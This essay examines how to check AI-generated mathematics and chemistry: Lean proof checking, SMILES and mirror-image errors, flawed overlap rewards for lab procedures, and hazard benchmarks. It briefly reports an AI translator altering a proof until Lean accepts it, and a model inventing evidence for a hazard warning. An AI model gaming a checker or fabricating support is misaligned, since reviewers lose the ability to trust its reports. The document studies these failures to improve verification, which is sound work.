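On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The wrong sign would hardly have affected the result of a text comparison.

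Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn because someone found an error within a day. That rate is little help in estimating how many other errors remain. But finding these errors so quickly is encouraging, since Chang's survived for five years, and it shows one advantage of publishing a whole argument for others to check.

About 45% of the manuscripts included a stronger check: code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify step by step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts included Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean prevents sign errors, because all three withdrawals go back to one mistake. Even if sign errors were equally common with and without Lean code, a single error would have a 55% chance of being in a manuscript without it.

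The better argument is that Lean accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. A single unjustified step, such as turning $a-b$ into $a+b$, makes Lean reject the whole proof, however good the rest is. A complete proof also covers every case the theorem describes, not just the inputs someone tested.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a theorem expresses what its author meant. Suppose the hospital wants a proof that the pump is safe, and someone writes the theorem "the remaining allowance never falls below zero". This is true of the developer's patch, which gives a dose only if the allowance covers it, but also of the "+=" patch, in which the allowance never falls at all. Lean would accept a valid proof for either one. The theorem should have been "the total dose given never exceeds the limit". The "+=" patch exceeds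 the limit on the third dose of 4 mg, so this theorem can't be proved for that patch.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the general problem as a translation that a person has to read. An error in the proof stops the checker, while an error in the statement can produce a theorem that is true but beside the point.

The Lean code may also cover less than the manuscript does. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the Xena post about 290 of OpenAI's theorems that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a more limited result, Corollary 5.4. Although OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, a reader who saw only that Lean code was attached could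 easily assume it did.

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026 needs the same care. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also state that infinitely many such spheres exist, but the check of the single counterexample doesn't cover that.

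Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. The written proof could then be wrong even though the Lean proof is right. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, because the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so none can guarantee a faithful translation.

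If the Lean statement is faithful to the theorem, the theorem is true whether or not the written proof is sound. But someone who wants to learn from the written proof, or reuse one of its steps, still needs to know that it is sound. The impossibility result covers all mathematical texts at once, while a mathematician who wants to trust one theorem has to settle the meaning of only one statement.

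Lean still has a few technical loopholes. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, so anything that relies on it is unproved. The ten results that noze examined had no such gaps in their main files. Lean has also had at least one bug that could let a false proof through, and the Xena post recommends several tests before anyone trusts AI-generated Lean code. Once the code has passed them, a person can skip the proof, which may run to hundreds of pages, and read only the statement and the definitions it uses. A wrong sign there is still easy to overlook, but the person has far less to check.

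## Chemistry and the hazardous reagent

Chemistry also has a formal notation that programs can check, but it describes molecules, not laboratory procedures. Language models write molecules as short strings of characters and procedures as prose. One wrong character in a string can turn a medicine into a toxic compound, and one wrong reagent (a substance added to cause a reaction) in a procedure can start a fire.

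### One molecule, many strings

The usual notation is SMILES, which David Weininger published in 1988. Letters stand for atoms, "=" marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. Most hydrogen atoms are left out. A program writes the string by moving from atom to atom, and it can start anywhere (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026, *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*). Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is `CCO` from one end and `OCC` from the other.

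Some molecules have two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, and SMILES distinguishes them with "@" and "@@". Penicillamine is one of these. One form is a medicine for Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body. The other is toxic because it interferes with vitamin B6. The table compares three strings with the medicine's usual one:

| String | Molecule | Character similarity | Usual fingerprint similarity |
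|---|---|---|---|
| `CC(C)(S)[C@@H](N)C(=O)O` | The medicine | 1 | 1 |
| `CC(C)(S)[C@H](N)C(=O)O` | Its toxic mirror image | 0.98 | 1 |
| `OC(=O)[C@H](N)C(C)(C)S` | The medicine, written from the other end | 0.62 | 1 |

The third string describes the medicine but has a single "@", because the choice between "@" and "@@" depends on the order in which the string lists the neighboring atoms. A checker that only searched for "@@" would reject this correct answer, much as a search for "+=" would reject a correct pump program.

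Character similarity here is the difflib score from the software example. It puts the toxic compound far ahead of the rewritten medicine. Chemists more often compare fingerprints, which are lists of the small fragments that a molecule contains. If two molecules have $a$ and $b$ fragments and share $c$ of them, their Tanimoto similarity is

$$T=\frac{c}{a+b-c}$$

This is the Jaccard index applied to fragments instead of words. It doesn't depend on how someone wrote the string, so a different string for the same medicine gets the maximum score. But the most common fingerprints don't distinguish mirror images unless the user turns on an option, so the toxic form gets the maximum score too.

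Turning the option on helps less with large molecules. Suppose the mirrored atom affects four fragments. With 20 fragments in all, the similarity falls to 16/24, or 0.67. With 100, it falls only to 96/104, or 0.92.

Embeddings don't reliably solve either problem. Kenneth and colleagues studied a version of MolFormer trained on molecules written in one standard form. Rewriting the same molecule's string from a different starting atom changed the model's internal representation more than corrupting the string until it described no valid molecule. As with the reversed instructions, the harmless change usually alters more text.

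Training can reduce this sensitivity. The strings `C=CCC` and `CCC=C` describe the same molecule, but a model in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) made different predictions for them. Further training on randomly rewritten strings removed much of the difference without harming performance. General language models can have the same weakness. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), rewriting the strings lowered the performance of OpenAI's o3-mini models by about 40% on a question about the shortest path between two atoms.

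BLEU can also score a wrong chemical name above a harmless variant. The systematic name of caffeine is 1,3,7-trimethylpurine-2,6-dione. In an example from *STOUT*, a program that translates SMILES into names, changing "dione" to "trione" gives a BLEU score of 0.87, even though "trione" means three oxygen groups and the name gives positions for only two. Writing the positions as "6,2" instead of "2,6" gives 0.71, although a chemist would still recognize caffeine.

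### Activity cliffs

Even a perfect measure of structural similarity wouldn't measure danger. Chemists generally expect similar molecules to have similar effects, which *Exploring QSAR Models for Activity-Cliff Prediction* (2023) calls the molecular similarity principle. Activity cliffs are exceptions, pairs of nearly identical molecules that differ greatly in how strongly they act on the same biological target.

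One common definition requires at least a tenfold difference in $K_i$, which is lower when a molecule binds more tightly. *GraphCliff* (2025) examines one such pair. Chemprop, a widely used program, gave the two molecules embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.997. Its prediction for one of them was off by 0.68 on a logarithmic scale, or nearly fivefold, because it had learned from the other. GraphCliff's model was off by only 0.02.

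This is one pair, chosen to illustrate the new model's strength. Even so, GraphCliff's embeddings of the pair had a cosine similarity of 0.972. The prediction improved because the model had learned to use a small difference, which would still barely change a reward based on the cosine.

The number of cliffs also depends on how one measures similarity. *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026) found that the number of cliffs in a single dataset varied about 50-fold between reasonable ways of representing the molecules, with the same similarity cutoff and potency measurements. *Activity Cliff Prediction* (2023) lists several competing definitions, including one for mirror images. If a procedure calls for a particular medicine, a checker should therefore test whether the output names exactly that molecule, not a similar one.

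### Scoring a procedure by its words

Laboratory procedures have no standard equivalent of SMILES, so early work compared them as text. Vaucher, Schwaller and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring experimental procedures from text-based representations of chemical reactions*, trained models on 693,517 reactions from patents to convert a reaction into a list of actions such as "add", "stir" and "filter". The best model had a BLEU score of 54.7. A procedure picked at random from reactions with the same number of ingredients and products scored 38.5, so much of the overlap came from wording that most procedures share.

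The researchers also asked a chemist to judge 500 pairs of procedures without knowing which came from the model. The chemist accepted 313 of the model's procedures and 299 of the references. In 122 pairs, the chemist found the model's version adequate and the reference inadequate, so a similarity reward would have pulled the model toward the worse procedure. In another 19 pairs, the two procedures were identical, and the chemist rejected three of those. This was one person's judgment, but it shows that a perfect match with a patent does not guarantee a sound procedure.

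Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation*, give the example of dangerously confusing sodium hydride (NaH) with sodium hydroxide (NaOH). Chemists routinely use sodium hydroxide dissolved in water, but sodium hydride reacts with water and gives off a flammable gas. In a 40-word procedure, writing "NaH" for "NaOH" lowers ROUGE-1 to 0.975, while writing the correct full name, "sodium hydroxide", lowers it further, to 0.963, because the name has two words.

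The team had GPT-5 grade procedures out of 100 instead. To test this judge, they altered the references and had it grade the results:

| Change to the reference | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Harmless synonyms, such as "MeOH" for "methanol" | 90.5 |
| A key reagent replaced | 39.1 |
| Two critical steps swapped | 39.7 |
| Both errors | 26.8 |

This is far better than any of the overlap scores did. However, the replacement reagents were chemically nonsensical, which makes them easier to notice than a plausible slip like NaH. The averages also don't show how often the judge missed an error completely.

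Liu and colleagues trained their model, QFANG, with a different reward. It compares each action with the reference and gives up to one point each for the type of action, its necessary details and its optional details. If a wrong reagent is one of two necessary details in a step, the procedure loses half a point. If the model instead describes a correct step as a different but equivalent type of action, the procedure loses all three points, so the reward penalizes a harmless difference six times as much as a possibly dangerous one. Liu and colleagues accepted this strictness about action types because it makes the reward easy to calculate.

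### Steps, order and reagents

Larger tests exist for biologists' procedures, called protocols. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) contains 556,171 exercises built from about 27,000 protocols. In one type of exercise, the model must decide whether a step contains a planted error in a reagent, a number or an operation. DeepSeek-R1, which had the best balance of precision and recall, caught 66% of the errors. Half the steps were sound, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 41% of them. GPT-4-turbo caught only 16% of the errors. These models are now old, but the abstract of a later version of *BioProBench* still reports large drops in performance on tasks that need exact quantities or awareness of safety.

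When models write whole protocols, the 2025 benchmark counts a reference step as present if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any step in the output. This threshold is low, since in the audit of safety gates described earlier, an instruction reversed from "withhold" to "administer" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. This scoring may therefore accept many of the same errors that the benchmark plants in its other exercise.

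Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, trained a model called Thoth with a more detailed reward. Thoth writes each step twice, as a sentence and as a record with fields for the action, the objects and parameters such as temperature. If the output has the right format, its sentences are short and every step is in its proper place, the reward is

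$$R=\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi d}{2M}\right)\left(o+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(O_i+\tfrac12P_i\right)\right)$$

$d$ is the difference in the number of steps, and $M$ is 60% of the number of steps in the reference, rounded down. The order score $o$ is 1 if the actions come in an acceptable order and 0 otherwise. For each of the $n$ matched steps, $O_i$ and $P_i$ measure the overlap in objects and parameters. The maximum reward is 2.5.

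The team also trained a version on a plain similarity reward made from BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore:

| Measure, out of 100 | Similarity reward | Thoth's reward |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 45.5 | 43.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Agreement on the order of steps | 52.4 | 73.3 |
| Agreement on actions, objects and parameters | 38.7 | 46.6 |

Training with the similarity reward produced text that matched the references slightly better but had the steps in a much worse order. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on overlap can miss what matters in a procedure. The comparison favors Thoth, though, because the last two measures come from the same scheme as its reward.

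The reward is less sensitive to a single wrong value. Suppose a ten-step protocol is perfect except that one concentration is 100 units where the reference has 10. The unit still matches, so the parameters overlap by a third and the reward falls by 1.3%. A wrong reagent lowers the reward by 6% if it is the only object in its step. Adding one harmless step lowers it by at least 3.4%, more than the tenfold error does. Sun and colleagues gave partial credit because researchers may tolerate errors in minor details when the logic of an experiment is sound. Partial credit is reasonable for a slightly wrong incubation time, but some concentrations aren't minor details.

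Newer tests also draw on expert judgment. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published protocols. Its weighted criteria cover the later steps that have to change as a result, which comparing reagents one by one would miss. *Fine-tuning large language models to generate single-atom catalyst synthesis procedures* uses BLEU only for an initial check of whether an output resembles a procedure, then uses structured comparisons and finally human reviewers.

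### Ingredients that usually go together

A drug formulation combines an active drug with excipients, the other ingredients that hold a tablet together or help in making it. In *FormuLLA*, Okubena, Mohammed and Elbadawi (2026) trained four language models on more than 1,400 formulations for 3D-printed medicines. Given a drug and its percentage, each model recommended excipients and their amounts. Llama 2 did best, with a BLEU score of 0.62 and an average ROUGE-1 of 0.78.

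Those scores barely reflect the quality of the recommendations, because every answer follows a template. One training example has 21 words, and only four of them are the names and amounts of its two excipients. An answer that got all four wrong would still score 17/21 (0.81) on ROUGE-1, which is higher than Llama 2's average.

The researchers noticed that high-scoring answers could lack a key ingredient such as a lubricant, so they designed another score, VELVET. It places ingredients in an embedding space according to how often they occur together, then measures the distance between the ingredients in the output and those in the reference, so a lower score is better. Llama 2 again did best, at 4.03. BioGPT came second at 4.7, even though its answers could contain invented names and strings of stray characters.

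VELVET ignores garbled language by design. A more serious weakness is that it averages the distances between all predicted and all reference ingredients, so a perfect answer doesn't score zero. Suppose the reference has three excipients on a line, with neighbors 4 units apart. Naming all three gives an average distance of 3.56. Naming only the middle one gives 2.67, which is a better score even though two ingredients are missing.

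A score for how often ingredients occur together can help find strange combinations, though some of these may be good new formulations. It can also miss a familiar combination that is wrong for the patient. The distance appears to depend only on the ingredients' names, so a tenfold error in an amount wouldn't affect it.

### Do models recognize laboratory hazards?

A model that could identify hazards reliably might catch its own mistakes. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o answered 86.55% of the text questions correctly. When models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, none scored above 70%. They did better in biology and physics than in chemistry, and better on common hazards (70.3% on average) than on improper operation (52.9%).

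GPT-4o-mini scored highest at identifying hazards (67.85%), partly because it listed more of them. When Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better.

These models are at least two generations behind the current ones. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 164 laboratory tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras. GPT-5.2 got 76.4% of the multiple-choice questions right, but its overall safety score was 53.7 when it had to describe the hazards and plan what to do. People scored 92.0% and 87.3. The second format is harder to score well on, but people's scores fell much less than the models' did, which suggests that the format explains only part of the models' drop.

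A model can also give a correct warning but cite false evidence for it. In an example from *PolyReal* (2026), OpenAI's o3 correctly identified the main hazards in a picture of a laboratory but invented details to support its answer. Someone who followed that answer might search for a heating device that wasn't there and overlook a real danger.

### Checks on structures, names and hazards

Programs can test some parts of a procedure without a language model's judgment. A chemistry program can rebuild a molecule from its SMILES string and rewrite the string in a standard form. The two strings for the penicillamine medicine then become identical, while the string for its mirror image stays different. The program also rejects strings that describe no valid molecule, but that test alone wouldn't catch the mirror image, which is a valid compound.

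A lookup table converts the names "isopropanol", "2-propanol" and "propan-2-ol" to the same structure. Vaucher and colleagues built such a table from patents. To allow for scanning errors, they converted capitals to lower case and did not distinguish between similar-looking characters, such as a zero and the letter O. This catches many harmless variations, but it also merges "CO" (carbon monoxide, a toxic gas) and "Co" (cobalt, a metal). A safety checker would need to keep the original capitals whenever a short formula is ambiguous.

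A checker that has identified a substance can look up its hazard class. The Globally Harmonized System defines the classes that appear on safety data sheets, such as flammable, corrosive or toxic. Sodium hydroxide is corrosive, and sodium hydride belongs to the class that releases flammable gas in contact with water. The checker could grade an error as more severe when a substitution introduces a new hazard.

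An incompatibility table covers pairs of chemicals. *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets*, from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, describes 68 groups of chemicals that tend to react in similar ways. NOAA's free database, CAMEO Chemicals, assigns each substance to one or more of these groups and predicts what could happen if two substances mix. Grouping keeps the task manageable by reducing the about 18 million possible pairs among the more than 6,000 chemicals in an earlier version to 2,278 pairs of groups.

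The predictions are only possible outcomes, and NOAA's *Chemical Reactivity Worksheet* warns that the older model doesn't predict catalytic interactions, in which one substance speeds up a reaction between others. False alarms are also likely, because chemists often mix substances to make them react. A checker can avoid many false alarms by flagging only hazardous pairs that appear in the output but not in the reference. It would then miss any hazard already in the reference.

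The table shows what each check would normally catch on its own:

| Error | Structure or name | Hazard class | Incompatibility table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image of a medicine | Caught if the text specifies the form | Often missed | Missed |
| "NaH" for "NaOH" in a step with water | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Concentrated acid for dilute acid | Missed | Caught if the database separates the strengths | Often missed |
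| Water added to acid instead of acid to water | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The same procedure on a much larger scale | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Concentration is easy to lose because it isn't part of a molecule's identity. Vinegar is mostly water with about 5% acetic acid, while pure acetic acid is flammable and causes severe burns. A lookup that strips words such as "concentrated" gives both the same structure. Vaucher and colleagues stripped such words to match names, which was sensible for their purpose but would be dangerous in a safety check.

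Laboratory training teaches people to add acid to water, never the reverse, because mixing the two releases heat, and adding water to acid can make the liquid boil and spatter. "Add the acid to the water" and "Add the water to the acid" contain the same words, so ROUGE-1 gives a perfect score. Thoth's reward would do the same if the record listed acid and water together as objects, because it compares objects as a set. *OSPAR*, a collection of annotated procedures, notes that reaction databases often lose the order of addition too, recording that A reacts with B but not which one the chemist added to the other. A checker needs separate fields for the substance added and the substance already in the container.

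An unsafe scale is harder to catch because every name, concentration and step can still be correct. If a vessel becomes ten times as large in every dimension, its volume grows 1,000-fold but its surface only 100-fold. The contents can then produce heat faster than the walls carry it away, even if the same mixture was safe in a small flask. A checker would need the total amount, the equipment and a limit set by someone who knows the reaction. Vaucher and colleagues removed quantities from their training data because patents reported them inconsistently, so their model's procedures contain no amounts to check until a chemist adds them.
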